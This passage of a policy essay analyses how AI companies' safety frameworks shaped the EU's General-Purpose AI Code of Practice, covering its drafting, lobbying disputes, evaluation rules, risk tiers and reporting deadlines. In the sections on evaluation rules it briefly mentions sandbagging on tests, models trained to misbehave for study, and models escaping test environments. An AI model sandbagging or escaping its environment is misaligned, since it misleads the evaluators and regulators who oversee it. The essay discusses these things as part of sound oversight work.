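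A list like this was very useful to officials looking for an industry norm, but it is weaker evidence that the method works. METR had helped write Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI's had much the same structure as METR's own outline, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Google DeepMind wrote its policy last and could read the other two. The three companies' agreement is therefore not an independent test of the procedure, and it is little evidence that a fourfold interval or a trial with students would catch a dangerous model.

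All three companies have since rewritten their policies. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026. The biggest change is a wider scope, which now includes harmful manipulation, misaligned models and, in the latest update, less extreme risks (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI's latest published version, its second, dates from April 2025. It cut the four levels to two, high and critical, and moved persuasion elsewhere (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way. Anthropic has applied version 3.4 since 8 July 2026. The most important change separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit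 to following alone (Anthropic, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy*).

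## Drafting the EU Code, September 2024 to July 2025

When work on the EU's Code began in autumn 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already using their own frameworks. The AI Act gave the drafters until 2 May 2025. They published three drafts and delivered the final text ten weeks late, on 10 July. The first draft included the companies' basic procedure, which stayed in every later version. The drafters also tried to set numerical targets for the quality of testing, but dropped them within three months. None of the three original frameworks had such targets.

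### Who wrote the text

The AI Office opened the process online on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission. It appointed thirteen experts, who drafted the code, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nine of them wrote the part on systemic risk, led by the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The AI Office chose the experts for their experience and independence, which included having no financial interests at stake.

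Companies, academics, civil society groups and governments could comment in writing and attend meetings. They sent 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Office reported more than 1,400 stakeholders and 18 meetings in a closing message, which appears in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified these workshops by saying that a code under Article 56 is addressed mainly to providers. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. Some 350 other organisations could not attend. The investigation's sources said that these organisations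 never received the minutes the organisers had promised to share.

Accounts of the general meetings differ. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes participants giving verbal feedback, questioning the chairs and answering polls. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants had to apply for a speaking slot, sometimes before they had seen the document under discussion, while everyone else stayed muted and voted on questions that participants had submitted beforehand. Both accounts could be true, since most people in a meeting of hundreds don't get to speak. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

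### The companies' procedure in the first draft

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) ends with a list of the chairs' sources, which include the Seoul commitments, responses from the provider workshop and a preliminary review of "existing best practices". In November 2024, existing practice in testing for dangerous abilities was largely the companies' own.

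The draft closely followed the companies' procedure. Signatories would each write a Safety and Security Framework and sort dangerous abilities into tiers of severity, including one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. They would run "best-in-class" evaluations with best-in-class elicitation, and state in advance when they would stop developing or releasing a model. The chairs suggested gathering evidence during training at, for example, every fourfold increase in effective compute, the interval in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A month later they changed this to every two- to fourfold increase, a range that includes OpenAI's figure. The chairs credited neither company in the drafts, but they are unlikely to have arrived at the same numbers independently.

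The chairs had the structure of a framework but few of the values to fill it. In a box of open questions, they asked what the severity tiers should be, whether a standard or consensus was forming, and what would make an evaluation thorough enough. The companies had mostly left the same questions open in their own policies.

Parts of the first draft went further than the companies had. Signatories would have had to send the AI Office the same risk report that their executives used to decide on a release. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and that legal departments might vet staff research on risks. The chairs dropped the requirement in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) and instead required companies to explain the reasoning behind a release. The objection has some force, because staff may write less candidly for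 a regulator. But the change also allows a company to keep one document for its executives and another for the AI Office, and the 737 MAX investigation showed how much a regulator can miss when it sees only what the manufacturer chooses to share.

The provisions most relevant to evaluations changed as follows.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
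|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments on systemic risk | 17 (called "measures") | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| Numerical targets | Planned | Provisional examples | Dropped | None |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required, with exceptions |
| Risks that every signatory must assess by name | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

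### Numerical targets

The second draft attached key performance indicators to many measures so that the AI Office could check whether a company had carried them out. For the highest risk tier, 80% of a company's evaluations had to be state of the art, and other researchers had to have reproduced half of them. Of all the evaluations in a model's report, 75% had to show high validity, meaning that the result was sound and would hold outside the test, and the company had to state the uncertainty of every evaluation.

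These targets would have been easy to check but also easy to meet without testing well. A company that reported ten evaluations for its highest risk tier, eight of them state of the art, would have met the 80% target even if the two poor ones were its only tests for biological weapons. It could also have raised its percentage by leaving out an old test that still gave useful results. The chairs defined a state-of-the-art method as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best, but they did not say how to find out what most researchers thought.

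The target for elicitation was bolder. For the highest risk tiers, the engineering hours spent on elicitation had to average 75% of those spent on the company's largest internal project outside safety. If that project took 40,000 hours, the company would have to spend 30,000 on elicitation. The wording leaves it unclear whether that meant all the evaluations together or each one. Still, the target addressed a real weakness in the companies' frameworks, in which they promised to draw out a model's full abilities but didn't say how much effort that required.

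*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped all the indicators in March 2025. The chairs explained that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and warned participants not to expect indicators in the final text. They said the draft generally aimed to simplify, and did not name anyone who had asked for this change. Industry had complained about the second draft. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called its rules overly prescriptive and "possibly dangerous", and a confidential Meta paper called the draft "regulatory overreach". The chairs may also have had doubts, since they had described the indicators as preliminary from the start.

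Bank supervisors faced a similar choice in 1996 and kept an imperfect numerical rule because they did not want to rely entirely on judgement. But they could count a bank's actual losses. The Code's indicators would have counted features of the testing, such as hours and reproductions, and there was no record of outcomes to show whether these made the tests more accurate. Dropping the indicators was defensible, but it left the AI Office without numerical measures of rigour to use in disputes with companies that know far more about their own tests.

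The number of systemic-risk commitments later fell from 16 to 10, but the substance changed less because much of the content moved into other commitments or the appendices. The final text no longer has separate commitments on assessment throughout a model's life, reviews of the framework's adequacy, external assessors, protection of staff from retaliation, or notifications to the AI Office. It also combines documentation and public transparency in one commitment.

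*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper in the German register, had argued for such streamlining from the providers' point of view. The final text was shorter, but it kept separate commitments for risk analysis, safety measures and security, which the paper had proposed merging. Protection for whistleblowers became weaker. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, point out that the final version only refers to the existing EU directive, which probably doesn't cover the companies' many employees in the United States.

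### External evaluation

The drafters documented the dispute over outside testing more fully than any other dispute about evaluations. The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, by the AI Office or suitable third parties. In a note to the second draft, the chairs reported that some respondents wanted stricter requirements and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers in particular argued that there were too few competent testers. They also feared that compulsory testing would turn into a requirement to get approval before every release.

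The chairs narrowed the duty in response. The second draft required outside assessors only if a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. A company that looked for qualified assessors in good faith and found none could rely on its own tests. Companies that did use assessors could disagree with their conclusions if they recorded the disagreement in their reports.

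The chairs' March 2025 draft again made outside assessment the default, requiring signatories to obtain it before release unless the model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". In their paper on that draft, the providers asked the chairs to make it optional. They cited a recital of the AI Act that mentions "internal or external testing", and argued that compulsory assessment would use up scarce staff for uncertain benefit. They proposed that the code merely encourage a company to use outside assessors, and only when the model posed additional risk, the company lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. Under the second draft, either additional risk or a lack of expertise had been enough to make outside assessment compulsory.

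The providers partly lost this argument. The final text requires independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to those already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a suitable evaluator. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a critique by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, objects that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. The exceptions could exempt many models, particularly if "similar" is interpreted broadly. Even so, a company must justify not using outside evaluators, which the voluntary version would not have required.

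### The list of risks

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft cut the list to five by treating automated AI research as part of a broader risk, the loss of human oversight. It also added a weaker category of risks for companies to consider, including privacy violations and environmental harm.

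Google and Microsoft both sent EU member states papers arguing that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the weaker category, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that the papers used identical wording. The third draft moved it there, so a company would have to assess discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to its model's most advanced capabilities.

The timing suggests influence but doesn't prove it, because the chairs could have reached the same conclusion from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk alone. The Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate when an employer uses it to sort job applications. But several legislators who had negotiated the Act thought the drafters were misreading it. In March 2025 they wrote to the Commission to express "grave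 concern" that the drafts were diluting the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The group included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act.

The final text partly reversed the change. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the text no longer treats these as secondary. ALLAI, which had campaigned on this point, welcomed the result. The chairs kept manipulation on the compulsory list, although the providers had also asked in their paper for its removal because it depends more on the finished product than on the model.

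### How far the draft matched published practice

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of how much of the Code companies were already promising to do. Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each measure under all 16 systemic-risk commitments in the third draft. The documents included company frameworks and model cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its abilities, limits and test results.

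For most of the measures, Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies. This supports the chairs' claim to have built on existing practice and makes it harder for the industry to argue otherwise. But five is a low threshold for a group of this size. If the study had covered thirteen companies, a measure could meet the threshold even if eight of them had published nothing on it. A passage can also be relevant without meeting the measure. A company that mentions "external red-teaming" in a model card has a precedent for independent testing, even if it chose the testers, set the terms and gave them three days. The researchers say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance.

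The study also can't show what the companies did, because a framework contains promises. A reader can't tell from it whether staff ran the tests with enough time, good elicitation and access to a model that didn't refuse requests. Some companies may also have done useful work that they never published. Model cards are better evidence because they report completed tests, but the company still decides what goes into them.

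The timing also makes it problematic to treat these passages as precedent. Under the Seoul pledge, companies had to publish frameworks by February 2025, three months after the first draft of the Code. Some may have consulted the draft when writing their policies. If so, part of the agreement between the policies and the Code would reflect the Code's influence on the companies.

In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who commented on the drafts, identifies areas where the final text went beyond common practice. One is risk modelling, in which a company sets out step by step how its model could lead to a particular harm. Another is risk estimation, in which it states how likely and how severe that harm would be. Companies usually only compared test results with a capability threshold. He also found that no company's framework fully covered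 all four named risks. For example, Anthropic's omitted manipulation and Meta's omitted loss of control.

The precedent was therefore strongest for having a framework and running tests. It was weaker for the harder task of working out what the results meant for people outside the company, and the Code's drafters had few tried methods to offer for this. Papadatos notes that companies may give their estimates in words instead of numbers.

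### The case for using company expertise

The argument for relying on company methods is that companies had almost all the unreleased models and experienced testers. To find out whether testing at every fourfold increase in compute was practical, drafters had to ask someone who had tried it. METR and government institutes also had relevant experience, but mostly from testing models that companies gave them access to.

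The drafters also had little time. A harmonised standard can take years, as Soder and Prović explain, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The drafters could hardly have invented and validated a new evaluation system by then, so the realistic alternative to company methods was a vaguer text.

Supporters can add that companies are more likely to follow rules that resemble what they already do. This mattered because signing the Code was voluntary. One civil society representative, speaking anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory, said that without the big companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed, while Meta refused. The signatures give the supporters' argument some support, though the prospect of less paperwork also gave these companies a reason to sign.

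A rule that only repeats what its signatories already do is useful because it stops them from quietly doing less later and brings slower companies up to the same level, but it won't make the signatories' models safer today. Papadatos reports that several developers had still not published any framework in July 2025, so the benefit of bringing up slower companies was real.

These premises justify asking companies how to run a test and what it costs, but not letting them decide how much danger the public should accept. An engineer at an AI company may know better than anyone how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but has no special authority on how much help is tolerable. The Code mostly leaves both decisions to the company, subject to the AI Office's review.

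### The critics and the drafters' replies

Critics of the process objected mainly to unequal access. On 30 June 2025, ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion. The chairs published no further draft between March and July, so outsiders could not see what changed or comment on it. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that the consultants who helped the AI Office manage the process had business ties to model providers. Wavestone, the lead firm, had worked with Microsoft and Google Cloud. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

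In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but headcount is a poor measure of their influence because they had private meetings and large policy staffs. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required a barrier.

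The drafters and the Commission could answer some of this criticism. The chairs had no financial stake, invited written comments on all three drafts, and in the second draft explained many of their changes and the objections that prompted them. The Commission said that providers needed direct discussions because the Code was addressed to them. In March 2025 it announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models. None of this explains why the minutes of the provider workshops could not be shared with trade secrets removed.

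The critics' main substantive objection is that the Code's minimum requirements are too low. ALLAI argues that the Code effectively formalises the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and leaves providers to set their own thresholds. In its view, commercial companies should not decide which risks to society are acceptable. Papadatos, who supports the Code, also regrets that companies define acceptable risk for themselves. He contrasts this with American aviation, where the FAA allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but concedes that comparable limits would currently be hard to set for AI.

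The chairs replied that fixed requirements could become outdated or, for safeguards, "actively counterproductive". They preferred to commit companies to results in proportion to the risk, and to update the details as the science improved. The final chapter accordingly says that signatories will often need to adopt at least the state of the art (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025)). The risk of requirements becoming outdated is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test, but a weaker reason to let each company set its own level of acceptable risk, since a limit on expected deaths, for instance, would not go out of date when a better test appeared.

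Industry groups thought the minimum requirements were too strict. *AI Act* (2025), a statement that the technology trade association CCIA Europe published on the same day as the final Code, called the Code a "disproportionate burden". Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the American government had already written to the Commission to oppose it. A trade association has reason to complain about almost any binding rule, so complaints from both sides don't show that the chairs found the right balance.

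The drafting record shows mixed evidence of corporate influence. Providers failed to make external evaluation voluntary or to remove manipulation from the list, and their success on discrimination was partly temporary. One person who worked on the Code for a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry resistance on external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The companies probably had less to object to in the safety chapter because its basic procedure was already their own in November 2024, before they had a draft to lobby against.

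## What the final Code requires of evaluations

The Code's Safety and Security chapter adds rules on quality, records and deadlines to the companies' basic procedure of setting thresholds, testing models and applying safeguards. The European Commission publishes the chapter with two others, on transparency and copyright, and says it is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In questions and answers updated in July 2026, the Commission says the Code creates no obligations of its own and only helps companies meet those in the Act. In practice, signatories still have to treat the chapter as a list of what the AI Office may check.

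### The company framework

Commitment 1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each company that signs it to write, apply and update a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. In the framework, the company must set out and justify its risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability or risk at which specified safeguards must be in place. It must also outline the safeguards for each tier, state who is responsible for managing the risks, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

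During development, the company chooses trigger points, such as a date or an amount of training compute, and runs quick evaluations at each one. These can be automated and don't have to meet the quality rules in Appendix 3. Before it places a model on the EU market, the company must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can reuse earlier work that still applies to the model.

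The exemption for quick tests saves money, but it can lead a company to miss a dangerous ability between full assessments. The company uses the results of quick tests to help decide whether to investigate further. If its staff test a half-trained model with a plain prompt, they may see no sign of the ability and carry on for months. The full assessment should catch the mistake before release, but by then employees may have been using the model for some time.

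A signatory must review its framework every 12 months after a release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing. The review covers whether the framework is still adequate and whether the signatory has followed it, including every departure and the reason for it. A signatory can still weaken its framework, but every new version needs a changelog, and the AI Office must receive the unredacted text within five business days of its approval.

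### What the company must test, and how well

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a paper on whether benchmarks can support compliance with the Act, defines capabilities as what a model can do and propensities as what it is likely to do in certain situations. Affordances arise from the interaction between the model, its interface and its users. For example, a model may be able to write malicious software but usually refuse. If a customer connects the model to the internet, it gains a way to spread the software. A set of exam questions would measure only the model's ability to write the software.

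Each company chooses its own evaluation methods. Measure 3.2 gives examples, such as uplift studies and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem), but none is compulsory. The only testing that every signatory must include is open-ended testing, in which people explore the model for behaviour that nobody predicted. This requirement is sensible because a fixed test detects only the behaviour its designer thought to look for.

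Appendix 3 sets the quality rules for the full assessment. An evaluation needs internal validity, meaning the result is as accurate within the test as the science allows. It also needs external validity, meaning the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce the result. The glossary suggests ways to show these qualities, such as using adequate sample sizes, repeating runs and keeping test questions out of the training data, but none is required, and the chapter sets no minimum sample size or number of runs.

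The AI Office could still use them to object to a weak study. The glossary mentions statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. An uplift trial as small as OpenAI's in 2024 would have little power. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, a company would need about 80 people in each group. An official could reasonably ask why a company with billions in revenue recruited far fewer.

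The Code's elicitation rules require companies to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model's capabilities, and to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model in the company's own risk scenarios. Companies must also give the model tools similar to those it will have when deployed.

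The choice of scenario therefore affects how much work the testers have to do. Careful prompting might be enough if the company's only biological scenario is a student using a chatbot, but the testers would have to retrain the model if the scenario is a well-funded group that steals and retrains it. Because the company writes the scenarios itself, it could make testing easier by choosing modest ones, though the general requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation limits how much easier.

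Companies also have to test their safeguards, and the testing must be more thorough the more the release decision relies on them. A company that considers its model safe without a filter doesn't need to attack the filter very hard. But if only the filter prevents the public from using a dangerous ability, the company has to test with thorough attacks, including attempts to trick the model and to train away its refusals.

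The evaluation team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. A relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work would each indicate that someone is qualified. The team must also have enough time, computing power and engineering support, and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

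Independent external evaluators must also test the model, under the same quality rules, unless an exemption applies. They must have expertise in the risk and good information security, and must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management. The definition leaves open whether a large fee makes an evaluator financially dependent. The company chooses the evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office. It must not store or analyse their questions and the model's answers without permission. This restriction makes it harder for the company to prepare its next model for the same test.

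### Risk tiers, the safety margin and the release decision

For each of the four named risks, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. The company can also include other metrics, such as the model's tendencies or a risk estimate. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the company must define a new tier once its model reaches the highest one. The Code doesn't specify where any tier should begin.

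The company must also apply a safety margin that allows for improvements after testing, possible failures by testers to draw out the model's full abilities, and possible ways for users to get around safeguards. The chapter doesn't specify the size of the margin, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute.

Suppose a company's cyber tier begins when a model can complete half the steps of a simulated attack, and its new model completes 44%. With a margin of five percentage points, the model is still below the tier and the company can release it with its present safeguards, but with a margin of ten points, the company must treat the model as having reached the tier. The company could plausibly justify either margin, and the Code has no rule for choosing between them.

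The company also has to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it can do so in words. Two companies might both report a "moderate" risk when one means a 1 in 100 chance and the other means 1 in 10,000. The AI Office would have to ask what each company meant before it could compare the two estimates.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must take steps such as delaying, restricting or recalling the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. The chapter doesn't define acceptable risk. The company writes its own criteria and explains why they keep the risk acceptable.

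The Code requires signatories to define their tiers in advance and to record why they change their framework, but it sets no minimum interval between changing a tier and releasing a model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore only partly right that defining tiers in advance stops companies from easily adjusting their tolerance before a release. A company surprised by a test result could raise the threshold, explain the change and release the model anyway. That would be risky, since the AI Office would soon have the test results and both versions of the framework, and could reject the explanation.

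### The Model Report

The company justifies each release in a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires it to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The company must also describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

Measure 7.3 requires the company to report all relevant evaluation results and explain how it ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities. Where possible, the company must compare the scores with human results. It must also compare the risks of the model with safeguards to those of the fully elicited model, so that the AI Office can see how much safety depends on the safeguards. The company must include reports by outside evaluators as far as confidentiality allows.

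For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let an official check, for instance, whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the software crashed. However, five samples will usually reveal only common faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of all runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

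| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 5 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 10% | 149 |

Rare behaviour can matter in these tests, because a model that breaks out of its test environment in even 2% of runs is dangerous. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but this works only if the company notices the run and recognises its importance. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample, and probably should for important tests.

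The public sees much less. Companies have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. Most independent researchers won't be able to find the mistakes that the AI Office misses.

### A release calendar

The chapter contains enough deadlines and suggested periods to work out a timetable for one release. The hypothetical calendar below assumes a Monday launch, no public holidays and a company that looks for outside evaluators through an open call.

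| Time | Step | Status of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks before launch | Company opens a call for outside evaluators | 20 business days is an example of a reasonable search |
| 8 weeks before | Call closes, and internal and external teams start testing | 20 business days is an example of adequate time |
| 4 weeks before | Testing ends, and the company weighs the results and its safeguards | No set period |
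| 2 weeks before | Last day to confirm the framework | Fixed |
| 1 week before | AI Office receives the framework, if the company confirmed it on the last day | Fixed, five business days |
| Launch | AI Office receives the Model Report | Fixed, with possible delay |
| 3 weeks after | Last day for a delayed report | Fixed, 15 business days |
| 6 months after | AI Office receives an updated report on a model that is among the company's most capable | Fixed, with exceptions |
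| 12 months after | Company reviews its framework | Fixed, or sooner if there is cause |

A company in a hurry could shorten this schedule considerably by finding its evaluators earlier, starting tests four weeks before launch and confirming the framework halfway through. It would then have to finish its analysis as the tests ended, with little time to respond to a bad result. The Code would still require it to delay the launch if the risks were unacceptable, but the company might already have announced the date.

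A company must also confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, and this deadline often falls earlier than the one two weeks before launch. The Act requires that notification within two weeks of the company learning that the model meets the criteria or will do so. If a company notifies the Commission 20 weeks before launch, it must confirm its framework at least 16 weeks before launch. The deadline two weeks before launch comes first only if the company notifies the Commission less than six weeks before launch.

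A company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and the Office may see none of the test results until launch day. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the company is proceeding but can omit the detailed test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before any regulator sees them. In extreme cases the AI Office can have a model withdrawn, as Soder and Prović point out, but if the company has published the weights, withdrawal won't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

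### "Best practice", "state of the art" and "appropriate"

The European Commission expects to review the Code at least every two years. To keep the chapter current between reviews, the drafters relied on three terms whose meaning changes as methods improve. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks at a given time. It defines the "state of the art" as the most advanced research, governance and technology in the field, which is a higher level than best practice. An "appropriate" measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and can be best practice, state of the art or something newer.

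These definitions could raise the required standard over time. Suppose every provider uses the same set of biology questions, called method A. A university then publishes method B, which finds dangerous abilities that method A misses, and two other teams reproduce the result. Method A is still best practice, but method B is now the state of the art. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, so signatories should switch. Once they all accept method B, it becomes best practice, and the next improvement sets a higher standard.

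Measure 7.6 could require a company to reassess a model it has already released. A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release has been materially undermined, and the measure lists a much better evaluation method as one example of such grounds.

The process can also fail if a company argues that method B is unproven or doesn't suit its model. The company must keep a justification for its choice but only has to produce it if the AI Office asks. Neither the Act nor the Code explains who settles the argument, according to The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with an Oxford University research group. The memo argues that the wider expert community should decide what is state of the art, through means such as peer review and independent reproduction.

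That reading fits the glossary well. If providers' acceptance were enough to make a method state of the art, the term would mean the same as best practice. The distinction matters because best practice depends on acceptance by a small group of providers. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. If those providers all stopped using an expensive test, it might no longer be best practice, but it could remain the state of the art if outside researchers still considered it the best method.

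Outside researchers often lack access to unreleased models and the money for large tests, so much of the most advanced research may happen inside the companies the Code regulates. The Future Society recommends that the AI Office keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, open to proposals from anyone, and ask its Scientific Panel of independent experts for opinions on disputed ones. Without a process like this, each company will in effect be the first to judge whether its own methods are state of the art.

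Taken literally, the definitions also mean that there could be no state-of-the-art method for a company to use. If every provider adopts the best method in existence, that method is best practice, and nothing goes beyond it. The chapter's recitals call for interpretation in light of its purpose, so the AI Office would presumably accept the best available method.

The Code requires evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling and risk estimation to be at least state of the art. The company's risk tiers, safety margin, trigger points and safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which can mean whatever providers generally accept. The required standard therefore rises more reliably for measuring risk than for deciding how much risk is tolerable.

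The AI Office could argue for a stricter reading. The framework as a whole must be state of the art, and under recital (a) appropriate measures will "often" have to meet that level, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with a simpler method. Even so, a company with an unusually high threshold could have excellent tests and still claim to have followed the Code.

Under Recital (f), if a company can show that an alternative method gives equal or better safety results more efficiently, that method should count as advancing the state of the art and merit consideration for wider use. This reduces the risk that a rule keeps an old method in use after a better one exists.

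It is hard to show that a replacement method gives equal results. Suppose a company wants to replace a month of expert attacks on its filter with an automated attack that takes two days. It could plant 20 weaknesses in the filter and find that the experts discover 17 and the automated attack 18. That would be useful evidence, at least for weaknesses like the planted ones. If the company wanted to replace a human uplift study for biological weapons, it would have no known right answers to check the new test against. A cheaper test might agree with the expensive one on every past model and fail on the next. The company has the burden of proof, and the AI Office shouldn't treat agreement on a few weak models as sufficient.

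### A "similarly safe or safer" model

A signatory can skip external evaluation of a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2, the earlier model must qualify as a safe reference model. It qualifies if it has completed the full assessment and the company has sent its report to the AI Office. A model released before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 also qualifies, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

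The rule for older models is generous, because these models may never have had an external evaluation or an assessment under the Code. The Act gives providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The drafters needed some starting point, and a model that millions of people have used without known disaster is a reasonable one for some risks, but a year or two of use is little evidence that a model won't cause a rare catastrophe.

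The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Finally, the models must have no known difference, such as access to new tools, that could foreseeably make the new one materially more dangerous.

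In this example, a company released Model A in March 2025 and now wants to release Model B. The names and scores are invented, and each benchmark has 200 questions.

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Virology knowledge | 62% | 61% |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 48% | 48% |
| Planning an experiment | 71% | 72% |

Model B scores one percentage point higher on planning. The company calls the difference negligible, foresees no new scenario and finds no important change in the model's design. It records these reasons in the Model Report and releases Model B without an external evaluation of its biological risk.

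Whether the company has followed the rule depends on the statistics. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √[(0.71 × 0.29 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 200], or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for Model B's advantage therefore runs from about −8 to +10 points. The interval would probably be narrower because both models answered the same questions, but the test still can't rule out a sizeable improvement. The company would need around 4,000 questions to reduce the margin of error to about two points.

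Appendix 2 requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for this kind of error. On a strict reading, Model B should fail, because 200 questions are too few to show that it is no more capable. On a looser reading, 72 is close enough to 71 for it to pass. The company makes that judgement first, and the AI Office may not see the reasoning until the model is on sale.

Small increases could also add up. If Model B completes the full assessment, it can become the reference for Model C, which might score 73%. After five such releases, the planning score would have risen from 71% to 76%, although no single increase looked important. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly require a comparison with the original model, but the AI Office could prevent this gradual rise from being missed by asking for one.

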